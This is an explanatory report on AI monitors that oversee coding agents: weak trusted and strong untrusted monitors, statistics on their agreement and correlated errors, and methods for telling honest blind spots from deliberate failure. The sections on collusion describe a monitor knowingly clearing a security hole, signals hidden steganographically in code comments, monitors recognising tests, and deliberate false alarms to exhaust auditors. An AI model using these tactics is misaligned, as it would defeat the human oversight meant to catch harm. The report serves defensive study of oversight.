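# Disagreement and Collusion Among AI Monitors as Signs That Oversight Is Failing

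## How AI monitors check other AI systems, and what can go wrong between them

In AI monitoring, an AI model or a simple program checks another AI system's activity for anything that looks harmful or unauthorised. The monitored systems are mostly agents, which are language models that edit files, run commands and operate other software for a person, sometimes on tasks that last a whole day. The monitor reads a record of that activity, called a transcript, and either flags it for a closer look or clears it.

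The largest developers now run monitors on the agents their own staff use. OpenAI described a layered monitoring system in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). In August 2026, Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal uses of its frontier agents. The news site Diario TI reported in *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026) that Google DeepMind had run a prototype monitor on about a million tasks by coding agents.

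The monitor is often an AI model too, so the operator has to decide how much to trust it. Whether two monitors of different kinds agree gives the operator some extra evidence. But a disagreement, or a long period in which neither monitor flags anything, can come from ordinary mistakes or from something much worse, and the records may look the same in either case.

### Why developers hand the watching to AI

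AI agents produce far more activity than people can read. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent roughly $400,000 on AI analysis of about 1,300 transcripts from the 2026 Hugging Face incident (Hall and Thompson, 2026, *How reliably can AI audit AI?*). OpenAI's later review of its agents' unauthorised activity reportedly costs more than $500,000 a day (The Indian Express, *When AI agents slip the leash*). Agents also have more power to act than they used to. Between November 2024 and February 2026, tools for direct action, such as editing files, running code or moving money, rose from 27% to 65% of the tools agents use (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026, *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale*).

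Human attention is the scarcer resource. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 described an AI supervisor that read employees' coding sessions and raised on the order of 10,000 flags a week. A second model filtered out common kinds of false alarm, a summarising tool condensed the rest, and a researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts. If each flag took a person ten minutes to review, checking all 10,000 would require about forty people working full time.

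Asking a person to approve each command doesn't get around this. Anthropic's coding tool usually shows its user any command outside a pre-approved list, but Anthropic considers this check weak, probably because almost none of the commands are malicious and users stop being careful. Most users also let code changes through automatically. Security teams have the same trouble with their own alerts, many of which are false, and Srikumar and Nguyen cite a burnout figure of 71% among staff in security operations centres. AI monitors also cost money, and Srikumar and Nguyen put the extra running cost of one set of real-time classifiers at over 20%, but developers can add monitors much faster than they can hire and train analysts.

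Some work is too hard for people to judge. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a research plan from Google DeepMind, gives the example of a person grading a move by AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players. The person can see the move but can't tell whether it is good. OpenAI reports on its alignment blog that AI judges reading millions of conversations picked out some faults that users apparently could not perceive. This is a reason to want AI monitors but also to worry about them, because people will struggle to confirm a verdict about a fault they can't see.

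### One code change and its three readers

In a hypothetical case, a developer at an online shop asks an agent to speed up a slow page. The agent edits forty lines, and the page loads faster. But one edit removes the check that an invoice belongs to the customer requesting it, so any customer can now open other customers' invoices. The same edit could come from an agent optimizing only for speed, since the check took time to run, or from one trying to create a security hole.

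The change goes first to a weak trusted monitor, a less capable model or simple program that its operators judge unable or unlikely to deceive them. Here it could be a rule that flags every edit to access checks, or a small older model that was given many examples of bad edits. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, OpenAI's first layer uses simple monitors called activation probes. These small classifiers check a model's internal activity for suspicious patterns, and OpenAI tunes them to miss little, accepting some false alarms.

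The second monitor is a strong untrusted one, a highly capable model whose honesty nobody has established. It is often a copy of the model it watches. It can follow the code from file to file and work out whether some other part of the shop's software repeats the missing check. The last step is a human audit, in which an engineer opens the change, tries to load a stranger's invoice, and rules on the case. Operators judge both monitors against that ruling, although it is an imperfect reference. Shah and colleagues warn that people may be systematically biased even on fairly simple questions, and they propose giving the human judge help from two copies of a model, each trained to point out flaws in the other's output.

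Few changes go through all three readers. Shah and colleagues recommend a hierarchy, in which a cheap monitor reads everything and passes only suspicious or unclear cases to a more expensive one. This saves a lot of money, but it hides disagreements. If the cheap monitor clears the invoice edit, the expensive one never reads it, and the operator never learns that the expensive one would have flagged it. OpenAI partly addresses this by sending a random 5% of the activity that passes its first screen for further review, according to NDTV Profit.

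### Why weakness is a reason for trust, and strength is not

To let harm through deliberately, a monitor would have to recognise that the case was real and not a test, work out what the other system wanted to hide, and clear the case without revealing its intent in its written reasoning or its record. A small model probably lacks the skill to do this. Shah and colleagues therefore say the simplest approach is to use monitors that are incapable of collusion, and to check this by testing their situational awareness (how much a model knows about what it is and where it is running) and strategic reasoning.

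This kind of trust covers only a monitor's honesty. A weak monitor may sincerely clear the invoice edit because it didn't understand the code. The trust is also temporary, because developers have to replace their monitors with better ones to keep up with better agents. Shah and colleagues say that safety arguments based on inability in general may soon stop applying.

Another proposed ground for trust, called bootstrapping, is to have the previous generation of AI, already aligned (trained to do what its developers intend), judge the new one. Anthropic does something close to this. A Claude Opus 4.5 supervisor watched Opus 4.6, and by April 2026 Opus 4.6 was watching its successor, Claude Mythos Preview. These monitors are weaker than the models they watch, as Diario TI notes, but they are hardly weak in absolute terms, so they fall somewhere between the two types. Anthropic trusts its evaluator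 models mainly because people spent dozens of hours reviewing their outputs, and partly because Opus 4.5 has behaved consistently in real use. It also reports that when testers deliberately tried to make Opus 4.5 scheme (pursue a hidden aim while appearing to cooperate), the model was poor at doing so subtly. But bootstrapping depends on the earlier training having worked, so as a safeguard against failed training, it assumes much of what the operator wants to establish.

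A strong monitor poses a problem because spotting a subtle bad edit takes much the same abilities as covering one up. A model that can work out what the missing invoice check means can also work out what would happen if it reported it. If the monitor is a copy of the agent, it probably shares any hidden aim that training gave the agent. "Untrusted" here means that the operator doesn't have enough evidence that a monitor is honest, though many untrusted monitors may be.

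There is a limit to what a dishonest monitor can get away with, and I think it is easy to underrate.

 

Shah and colleagues point out that a monitor that lets through half of an agent's bad behaviour still exposes the rest. If an agent made ten harmful edits and the monitor had an independent one-half chance of clearing each, all ten would get past about one time in a thousand. The monitor is therefore useful to the agent only if it lets almost all of its bad behaviour through, and an operator can test for that kind of regularity.

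### The four possible outcomes

Suppose both monitors read the invoice edit. Each either flags it or clears it, and any combination of verdicts could have an innocent explanation or a worrying one.

| Weak trusted monitor | Strong untrusted monitor | Innocent explanation | Worrying explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flags | Flags | The agent dropped the check by mistake, or both monitors overreacted to a harmless edit | The agent opened the hole on purpose |
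| Flags | Clears | The strong monitor found the same check elsewhere in the code | The strong monitor recognised the hole and let it pass |
| Clears | Flags | The strong monitor is over-cautious, or simply understood more of the code | The agent's harmful edits are now too subtle for the only monitor the operator trusts |
| Clears | Clears | The edit is safe | Both monitors have the same blind spot, or the weak one missed the hole and the strong one kept quiet |

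When both monitors flag an event, the innocent explanation is often right. According to Diario TI, Google DeepMind says most of the events its prototype flagged came from the agent's misunderstanding or overeagerness, with no adversarial intent.

A split is a case that one monitor flags and the other clears. A human audit can usually settle whether the edit was harmful, but it is harder to tell why the strong monitor cleared it, because a monitor that missed the hole and one that noticed it but didn't report it return the same verdict. Some splits occur without either monitor making a mistake. Chetan Arora, a software researcher at Monash University, told The Indian Express that a monitoring system is only as good as the boundary it checks against, and many organisations never write down what their agents may do. If the shop has no rule about who may change access checks, two honest monitors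 can reasonably disagree.

Joint silence is a case or period in which no monitor raises an alarm. Operators hope for this outcome, but it leaves human auditors with no alarm to investigate.

### Names for the ways a monitor can miss

Suppose the shop's agents make 1,000 code changes in a week, and ten of those changes remove a check that the shop needs. A monitor flags eight of the ten, so its catch rate, the share of harmful actions it flags, is 80%. It also flags 20 of the 990 harmless changes, so its false-alarm rate, the share of harmless actions it flags, is about 2%. Although both rates are respectable, 20 of the monitor's 28 alarms are false.

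In practice, operators don't know how many bad changes a week contains, so they measure catch rates on cases whose answer they already know. One method is the planted case, a harmful action that the operator inserts to see whether the monitors report it. Anthropic tested its Opus 4.5 supervisor on 187 artificial transcripts of subtle attacks, and it caught 91% of them. False alarm rates are easier to estimate because most ordinary traffic is presumably harmless. One monitor in Anthropic's April 2026 risk report on Mythos Preview flagged 1.2% of ordinary traffic.

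If a second monitor also catches eight in ten bad changes, and the two make mistakes independently, both will miss a given bad change 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). If both always miss the same two in ten, the second monitor adds nothing. Monitors have correlated errors when they make the same mistakes more often than independent monitors would. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that this correlation is stronger between models from the same developer. Correlated errors, like low catch rates and high false-alarm rates, can occur without intent. For example, two monitors that learned from similar code may both mistake the missing invoice check for a routine tidy-up.

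Peer leniency is a model's tendency to judge or report on another AI system, or on its own work, more favourably than the facts warrant. For example, a monitor shows peer leniency if it clears an invoice edit from an agent but would flag the same edit from a human contractor. This can happen without any plan. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reported that AI judges give higher scores to models similar to themselves. A preference for familiar-looking answers could produce this effect.

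Collusion means AI systems acting together, through communication or shared expectation, to defeat the purpose of a check. For example, the strong monitor recognises the hole in the shop's security but lets it through because it expects that a copy of itself would do the same. This requires no message between them. When systems do communicate, they may use steganography, which hides information in text or data that looks ordinary to an outside reader. A comment in the agent's code could look to an engineer like a note about page speed but mean something else to another copy of the model. Shah and colleagues mention rewording the agent's output and removing irrelevant detail before the monitor reads it, to limit such hidden signals.

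So far there is much better evidence for the innocent causes than for collusion in real use. Anthropic considered whether the Claude models that scored and monitored Mythos Preview might have cooperated with it to hide misalignment, and judged this unlikely. Its researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts in key settings, and picked a substantial minority of them by random sampling, text searches and other methods that don't depend on a model's scores. They found few important misses and no warning signs of deliberate tampering. These findings are reassuring about frequent collusion, but less so about rare collusion.

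### What it means for oversight to fail

Oversight is failing when the operator's beliefs about what the AI systems do no longer match what they do. If the shop's owner believes that no agent removed an access check this month, and agents removed three, oversight has failed on that point. This is true whether the monitors were dishonest, mistaken or working from a vague rule, though the repair depends heavily on the cause. By the same standard, oversight can be working well in a week when monitors often disagree, provided that audits resolve the disagreements and the owner's beliefs change accordingly. Frequent false alarms can also damage oversight, by persuading the owner that careful agents are reckless.

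Monitoring can also fail when every verdict is correct. Arora told The Indian Express that current monitoring is particularly likely to miss coordination between several agents that is visible only at the group level. Monitors that read one transcript at a time could correctly clear each one and leave the operator unaware of what the agents did together.

No single method reveals every gap in oversight. In *How we measure alignment* (2026), OpenAI combines fixed tests, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial auditing, and discusses where each falls short. Anthropic went further in one respect and specified when its risk argument for Opus 4.6 would stop covering later models. One condition is a risky deployment in which fewer than 25 technical staff have any meaningful view of what the model does. Another is a critical safety or security research function where models do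 nearly all the important work and no human expert routinely reads it closely enough to spot serious problems.

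## Working out how often monitors should agree

An operator can conclude very little from the fact that two monitors gave the same verdict on 97% of last month's actions. Two careful monitors could agree that often, but so could two poor ones that hardly ever flag anything. The figure becomes useful only when compared with how often the monitors would agree if both performed as usual and made their mistakes independently.

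### A million actions, a hundred of them harmful

Suppose the online shop's agents take a million actions in a month, 100 of them harmful. The weak trusted monitor catches 50% of harmful actions and falsely flags 2% of harmless ones. The strong untrusted monitor catches 90% and falsely flags 1%. Suppose also that the monitors' errors are independent, both among harmful actions and among harmless ones, so we can multiply their rates to find how often they should agree or disagree. For example, both should flag 0.5 × 0.9 = 45% of the harmful actions and 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.02% of the harmless ones.

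| Verdicts | Harmless actions | Harmful actions | All actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both flag | 200 | 45 | 245 |
| Only the weak monitor flags | 19,798 | 5 | 19,803 |
| Only the strong monitor flags | 9,799 | 45 | 9,844 |
| Neither flags | 970,103 | 5 | 970,108 |

The monitors agree on 970,353 actions, or 97.0%. They split on the other 29,647, and only 50 of those splits involve a harmful action.

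The 97% agreement rate depends almost entirely on harmless traffic. Suppose the strong monitor began to clear every harmful action. The two monitors would then agree on the 50 harmful actions that the weak monitor misses. They also agreed on 50 before the change, when both flagged 45 and both missed five. Raw agreement would therefore stay the same even though the strong monitor no longer caught any harmful actions.

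### Why kappa is close to zero here

The usual correction for this problem is Cohen's kappa, a statistic from 1960 that compares the agreement between two raters with the agreement that chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Chance agreement is how often the monitors would agree if each kept its flag rate but flagged actions at random. The weak monitor flags 2.0048% of all actions and the strong one 1.0089%. At random, both would flag about 202 of the million actions and both would clear about 970,065, so they would agree on 97.027%. They actually agree on 97.035%. Kappa is the difference, 0.000085, divided by the largest difference possible, 0.0297, which is about 0.003.

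The weak monitor catches half of all harm and the strong one catches nine-tenths, but their kappa is tiny because harm is rare. A kappa this low is usually taken to mean that two monitors have almost nothing in common. Of the weak monitor's 20,048 flags, 19,998 are false alarms, as are 9,999 of the strong monitor's 10,089. Since the false alarms are independent, kappa mostly reflects unrelated errors. If the operator ran the same monitors on a test set in which half the actions were harmful, raw agreement would fall to about 74% and kappa would rise to about 0.45, with no change to either monitor.

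Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, similarly objects that kappa mixes up how common a verdict is with how much two judges depend on each other. Kappa also equals 1 both when two monitors are flawless and when they make exactly the same mistakes. An operator looking for shared blind spots needs to know whether the monitors' mistakes coincide, which requires knowing the right answers.

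### Getting the expected rate from cases with known answers

The operator can build a test set from planted cases and from a random sample of ordinary traffic that people have audited. Both monitors have to read every case, even if the strong monitor normally sees only what the weak one passes on. The operator then counts the four outcomes separately for harmful and harmless cases, calculates each monitor's rates, and multiplies them to get the counts expected if the monitors were independent. Any difference between those counts and the actual ones is the correlated error.

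Suppose there are 100 planted cases, and the weak monitor misses 50 while the strong one misses ten. If their misses are independent, the weak monitor should miss about five of the ten cases that the strong one misses. It would miss all ten by chance less than one time in a thousand, so an overlap that large is strong evidence against independence. But it would miss seven or more by chance about one time in six, so an overlap of seven is weak evidence. A test with 100 planted cases can therefore reveal a large overlap, but it will often leave unclear whether a moderate one is due to chance.

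The mix of easy and hard cases also affects how often monitors should agree. Suppose 50 of the planted cases are easy and 50 are hard. The weak monitor catches 80% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones, and the strong monitor catches all the easy ones and 80% of the hard ones. Their overall catch rates are still 50% and 90%. Even if they err independently within each group, they will both miss eight cases, because all of the strong monitor's misses are among the hard cases, where the weak one does worst. An operator who expected five from the overall rates would mistake this effect of difficulty for a shared blind spot. To avoid this, the operator can calculate the expected counts within each level of difficulty and add them up. Kohli made a similar adjustment for a panel of AI judges, using disagreement among 100 human annotators as the measure of difficulty. It explained only 7% of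 the panel's shortfall against independent voting, or 13.5% with finer bands. Difficulty is therefore a real confounder, but probably not the main source of shared error among language models.

Some disagreement between monitors is noise, because a monitor can give different answers on the same case. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), four AI judges looked for the step at which an agent's run went wrong. The two GPT-6 judges gave the same answer in all three passes over most runs, but GPT-5.5 and OpenAI's o3 did so for only a minority of runs, so part of the disagreement between judges came from inconsistency within them. A monitor can also be consistent and still disagree with another evaluator. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), an AI judge repeated its verdict 98% of the time over 2,160 episodes of agent work, yet it agreed with the benchmark's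 built-in scoring only 49% to 68% of the time, depending on the task area and the agent. Running each monitor twice on the same cases is an easy way for an operator to find out whether monitors disagree despite being consistent or partly because they are inconsistent.

Without known answers, the operator can still learn a little from how often monitors disagree. If two monitors split on 3% of actions, one of them must be wrong each time, so at least one has an error rate of 1.5% or more. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (2025) develops alarms from this kind of reasoning, using only counts of agreement and disagreement. But agreement sets no such minimum on error rates. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) acknowledges that the logic can't give a warning when all the judges share the same mistake, which is what the operator is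 most worried about. The same paper treats the answer key as one more test-taker that may be wrong, and it is sensible to treat human audits the same way.

### Measuring whether mistakes coincide

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* builds its measure on an older one called error consistency. Error consistency has the same form as kappa, but its chance agreement is calculated from the models' accuracy instead of from how often they give each answer. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so their chance agreement is 82%. For two models with 50% accuracy, it is 50%. Error consistency is the amount by which observed agreement exceeds chance agreement, divided by the largest excess possible.

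Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement, or CAPA, changes error consistency in two ways. Error consistency counts two models as agreeing whenever both are wrong, but CAPA counts them as disagreeing if their wrong answers differ. CAPA also uses the probability each model assigns to each option, so two models that give the same answer 51% and 49% count as nearly identical. Observed agreement is the chance that the two models would pick the same option if each drew its answer from its own probabilities. Chance agreement is the figure expected from independent models. For example, if two independent models each put 70% on the right answer to four-option questions and split the rest evenly among the wrong options, they agree 52% of the time. That is 0.7 × 0.7 for both being right plus 0.3 × 0.3 ÷ 3 for both choosing the same wrong option.

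When monitors only flag or clear actions and give no probabilities, each can be wrong in only one way on a given action, so CAPA reduces to error consistency. On the 100 harmful actions in the running example, the monitors are expected to match on 50 by chance and do match on 50, which gives a value of 0. If the weak monitor also missed all ten of the actions that the strong one misses, the number of harmful actions that neither flags would double. The monitors would then match on 60, and the value would rise to 0.2, the maximum for these two catch rates. Kappa over the full million actions would rise only from 0.0029 to 0.0032. The choice of measure therefore matters less than whether it is computed on harmful cases alone.

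The study then compared 130 models from a public leaderboard on two sets of multiple-choice questions. It sorted them into five groups by accuracy and measured how similar each model was to others in its group from different developers. Models made more similar mistakes in the more accurate groups, and this trend was stronger among models tuned to follow instructions. Harder questions raised similarity only slightly, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend. The finding that judges score similar models higher came from a separate test with nine judges and 39 judged models. Similarity and score had an average correlation of 0.84, and a weaker link remained after the researchers controlled for the judged model's accuracy. All of these results are correlational. Showing that similarity causes the higher scores would require making a model less similar without making it worse, which the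 researchers describe as an open problem.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* measures agreement more simply, by how often two models give the same wrong answer on questions they both get wrong. The study applied this measure to two leaderboards, one with 349 models and 12,032 questions and the other with 71 models and 14,042 questions.

| Leaderboard | Same wrong answer, if picked at random | Same wrong answer, observed |
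| --- | --- | --- |
| Hugging Face (349 models) | 13% | 42% |
| HELM (71 models) | 33% | 60% |

On the Hugging Face leaderboard, models from the same developer agreed on their errors 6.6 points more, and models with the same base architecture 7.6 points more. On HELM, the difference for a shared developer was 2.2 points. More accurate models agreed more on their errors even after the researchers allowed for these factors. Some pairs agreed surprisingly often, such as Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, which gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no public link between the two. In a third dataset, 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and the more accurate models again made more similar errors.

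These percentages are probably somewhat too high. Both leaderboards draw on a question set called MMLU, and *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) reports that reviewers flagged 374 of 5,984 rechecked items, about 6%, as mislabelled. Two models that both give the true answer to a mislabelled question will count as sharing an error. Mislabelled items could make up more than 6% of the questions both models get wrong, because those questions are a minority of the total. Mislabelling probably does not explain the whole gap, though.

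When monitors can only flag or clear an action, two that are wrong about the same action must have given the same answer, so their rate of agreement when both err is always 100%. This measure becomes informative only if the monitors also report something with more than two possible values, such as the kind of harm or the line of code responsible.

The same study shows how shared errors can look like favouritism even when the judge has no preference for other AI systems. When one model graded another's answers in place of an answer key, it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake. Judges therefore overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same developer.

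### How alike today's judges are

Newer models also make correlated errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges of which of two responses was better. On 400 pairs from the RewardBench benchmark, the three were right 91% to 93% of the time. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.56 (0 would mean independence), and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

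The effect of correlated errors can be expressed as an effective number of judges, n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r), where n is the number of judges and r is their average error correlation. Ten smaller open-weight judges with a correlation of 0.21 provided about as much statistical information as 3.5 independent judges. Kohli's panel of nine models from seven families was equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent. Their unanimous verdicts were right 91% of the time, compared with an expected 99.99% for nine independent judges.

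For a pair of monitors, the most useful figure is the average error correlation between a frontier judge and a small open-weight judge, which Hossain and colleagues measured at only 0.07. This is partly because the judges' error rates are so far apart (about 11% and 34%) that their correlation can't exceed roughly 0.5, but 0.07 is low even against that ceiling. By the formula above, two monitors with a correlation of 0.56 are equivalent to 1.3 independent ones, and two with a correlation of 0.07 are equivalent to 1.9. This is decent evidence for pairing a weak monitor with a strong one, apart from any question of trust. However, the figure comes from judging chat responses and may not hold for spotting harmful code.

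The benefit of using monitors from different developers is less clear than the 2025 leaderboard results suggested. Hossain and colleagues found that frontier judges from different providers shared about as much error (0.42) as three Gemini models did with each other (0.40). Among their small judges, models of the same family were slightly less alike than others on one dataset and clearly more alike on another. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) compared 105 pairs of models on rough numerical estimates and found no detectable difference between pairs within a family and the rest. The two GPT-6 judges that looked for agents' mistakes agreed with each other far more than either did with GPT-5.5 or o3, although all four came from OpenAI. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), errors in forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini correlated at 0.77, compared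 with 0.1 to 0.3 typically for human forecasters. Buying the second monitor from another company may help, but an operator should measure how much the monitors' errors overlap before relying on it.

Building the second judge differently doesn't guarantee much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared ordinary language-model judges with "decision models", which return probabilities over a fixed set of answers and write no text. Two decision models (TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider) and three low-priced language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek all judged the same 5,003 pairs of a text and a criterion from seven benchmarks with human ratings.

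For each decision model, the researchers then took the 12 mistakes it was most confident about in each of seven sets and checked the language models' verdicts on the same cases. The language models repeated Jev's wrong answer in 242 of 252 verdicts, or 96.0%. Independent errors would have given 50.3%, after allowing for how often each language model gives that answer in general. For the Decider, they repeated the wrong answer in 86.5% of verdicts, against an expected 47.9%. More expensive models from the same three vendors gave similar results. This is a problem for layered monitoring because repeated errors were most common where Jev was most confident, and a cheap first monitor decides those cases alone.

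Rao and Callison-Burch list several possible causes, including overly literal reading of the criteria, unwritten conventions that guided the human raters, and habits the models picked up from similar training data, but their data can't show which of these were responsible. Some answers counted as errors may not be wrong, since 62 of Jev's 72 confident mistakes in the sets with several raters were on cases where the raters disagreed.

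### Twenty-seven programs and one million tests

Engineers faced this problem long before language models existed, in N-version programming. Several teams write the same program separately, the versions run side by side, and the majority output wins. The method should be very reliable if the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in a 1984 experiment, published in a journal in 1986 as *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

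Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before it counted as finished. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million further cases, and 23 of them were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, and eight failed together on two of those. If the failures had been independent, about 127 cases with two or more failures would have been expected, according to *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a post on the blog Shape of Code.

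One of the shared faults shows how this happens. The program had to decide whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle at one of the points is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. The fault made one affected version fail 231 times and another 37 times. The first version also failed in all 37 of those cases. In the preliminary analysis, every common fault appeared in programs from both universities.

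Some proponents of the method attacked the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* says these critics misdescribed it. The original conclusion was fairly modest. It said that the method may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it fails, and it covered only one small program, written mostly by people with little professional experience.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. Of 69 versions in three programming languages, 48 passed the entry tests. At least two of these failed together on 429 of a million cases, compared with an expected 115. Most of the faults came from one shortcut, in which the agents calculated the circle through three points when the task required the smallest circle containing them. Correlated errors make a second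 check less useful than it appears, but voting still reduced the average number of failures from 387 for a single version to 131 for a group of three.

Testing also cannot always establish whether monitors fail independently. Butler and Finelli, at NASA, argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence when failures have to be extremely rare. If two monitors each missed one harmful action in a thousand, and their misses were independent, both would miss the same action once in a million. Checking that rate would take several million planted cases, more than any operator has.

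### Blind spots and intent can leave the same counts

None of these measures can distinguish a shared blind spot from collusion. Suppose tests on known cases show that the weak monitor misses everything the strong one misses, so that ten out of a hundred harmful actions get past both. The strong monitor may fail to understand that kind of harm, or it may clear it on purpose. The verdicts are identical in either case, and so is any kappa, CAPA score or error correlation calculated from them.

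A large excess of joint misses should barely raise an operator's estimate that the monitors are colluding, because ordinary shared error often produces an excess of that size. The student programmers were told not to confer, yet their programs failed together about ten times as often as expected by chance. For judges from three rival companies, the figure was nearly eight times. Finding no excess is ambiguous too, because the monitors are measured only on known cases. A monitor that could recognise a test might show no unusual overlap on those cases and still let real harm through.

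To help distinguish collusion from error, an operator has to change something that would matter to a colluding monitor but not to a mistaken one. For example, the operator could present the same harmful edit once as an AI agent's work and once as a human contractor's. A monitor that doesn't understand the edit should miss the harm both times.

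## Reading a disagreement between a weak monitor and a strong one

In about two-thirds of the disagreements during the shop's month of a million actions, only the weak monitor raised a flag. If the strong monitor were deliberately approving harmful actions, some of them would be among those that only the weak monitor flagged. But honest monitors also disagree, for several reasons, and an operator has to rule those out before concluding that the strong monitor is approving harm deliberately.

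### Explanations for a split, and how to tell them apart

The same five explanations apply to the edit that removed the check on who may open an invoice, whichever monitor flagged it, though they take different forms.

| Explanation | Only the weak monitor flags | Only the strong monitor flags | Check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The weak monitor misunderstood | It didn't know that another file repeats the check | It didn't notice that the edit removes a check | Give it the missing file or an explanation of the code, and run it again |
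| Thresholds differ | Both saw a small risk, and the weak monitor flags smaller risks | Both saw a small risk, and the strong monitor flags smaller risks | Ask both for a risk score, and compare their false-alarm rates |
| Instructions differ | Its rule covers any edit to an access check, and the strong monitor's covers only proven holes | Its instructions mention customer data, and the weak monitor's don't | Give both the same written rule |
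| The strong monitor erred | It wrongly believed that another file repeats the check | It reported a hole that isn't there | Have a person try to open a stranger's invoice, then plant similar cases |
| The strong monitor acted on purpose | It recognised the hole and let it pass | It raised a false alarm deliberately, perhaps to use up auditors' time | Change who appears to have written the edit, and see whether the verdict changes |

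Before any of these checks, the operator should rerun both monitors to see whether the disagreement is just noise. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five AI models judge the same cases three times each. The two most consistent models changed their verdict on about 1% of cases, and the least consistent one on 17%.

The same study shows how missing context produces false alarms. Models reviewed restaurant recommendations, half of which broke one of the customer's requirements. The evidence was customer reviews, which in half of the trials weren't labeled with the restaurant they described. In those trials, about 60% of false alarms included the objection that the evidence couldn't be matched to a restaurant. Adding labels eliminated that objection. In the model most prone to false alarms, the rate fell from 96% to 65% on the cases with the most elaborate supporting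 account. An operator can similarly give the weak monitor the missing file and check whether it withdraws its flag. Asking the monitor how confident it is may not help, since the most suspicious model reported an average confidence of 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9 when it rightly accepted one.

Monitors that differ only in threshold can seem to differ in ability. Chen and colleagues separated the two with signal detection theory, which measures how well a judge can tell good work from bad (its sensitivity) and how much doubt it needs before it rejects work (its criterion). They varied how much detail the assistant gave about the steps it claimed to have taken. Without labels on the evidence, the most detailed account raised one model's false-alarm rate from 58% to 96%, while the rates for two Claude models rose much less, from 22% to 30% and from 26% to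 37%. All five models still caught nearly every error. So two monitors can be equally able to spot harm and still disagree, perhaps because only one of them read the agent's description of its own work. The study covered only 19 tasks, and the evidence of each error was always visible, so it doesn't show how such accounts affect a monitor when the harm is hidden.

Risk scores can help show whether two monitors disagree because their thresholds differ. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), simple rules decided the clear cases among 125 agent actions, and a language model scored the ambiguous ones from 0 to 100. The researchers moved the cut-off along the scale and recorded the missed dangers and false alarms at each point. If a small change in one monitor's cut-off removes most of the disagreements, a difference in threshold probably caused them. *Rating the Raters* (2026) describes a more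 formal method, Rasch measurement, which estimates each rater's severity separately from the seriousness of the item. Applied to monitors, it could show whether the strong one is more lenient overall or only on one agent's work, a pattern that a difference in threshold alone wouldn't explain.

Differences in instructions can make a correct verdict look like a mistake. In *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), AI judges flagged some answers that didn't contain the particular false claim being tested for, so the answer key counted those flags as false alarms. People reviewed 25 of the flags and found no genuine false alarms. In 22 cases the judge had found a different, real error, in two the key was wrong, and one was unclear. The sample was too small and targeted to give a general rate, but the result is a good reason to make each monitor name the rule and the line of code behind its flag.

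Strong monitors also make honest mistakes, and it is not unusual for a much simpler monitor to be right where a strong one is wrong. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studied agents that claim to have finished a task when they haven't. It scored monitors by how often they rated a random false claim as more suspicious than a random honest case, so guessing would score 0.5. On one benchmark, no language-model judge scored above 0.65 under any set of instructions, while simple classifiers tuned to the task scored 0.83. For the same amount of human review, the classifiers found four to eight times as many false claims as the best judge.

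Rerunning the strong monitor won't reveal a mistake it makes every time. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of what AI judges miss in the work of transaction agents, cites earlier research in which GPT-4 and Claude caught few real errors and checking their answers for consistency didn't help. A better check is to ask the strong monitor what the edited lines do, without asking for a verdict. If it correctly describes the hole in the edit it cleared, misunderstanding the code doesn't explain the verdict, although its threshold or instructions still might. A wrong description is weaker evidence that it misunderstood, since a dishonest monitor could give one on purpose.

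The human audit is still needed to establish whether the action was harmful. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a safety benchmark for agents, sends a case to a human reviewer when AI judges reach materially different verdicts. The reviewer receives the relevant policy, the agent's actions, the state of the system before and after, each judge's verdict and confidence, and a summary of why the judges disagreed. An operator who wants to evaluate monitors against the reviewer's ruling should probably withhold the monitors' verdicts until the reviewer has ruled.

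### How much one split changes the odds

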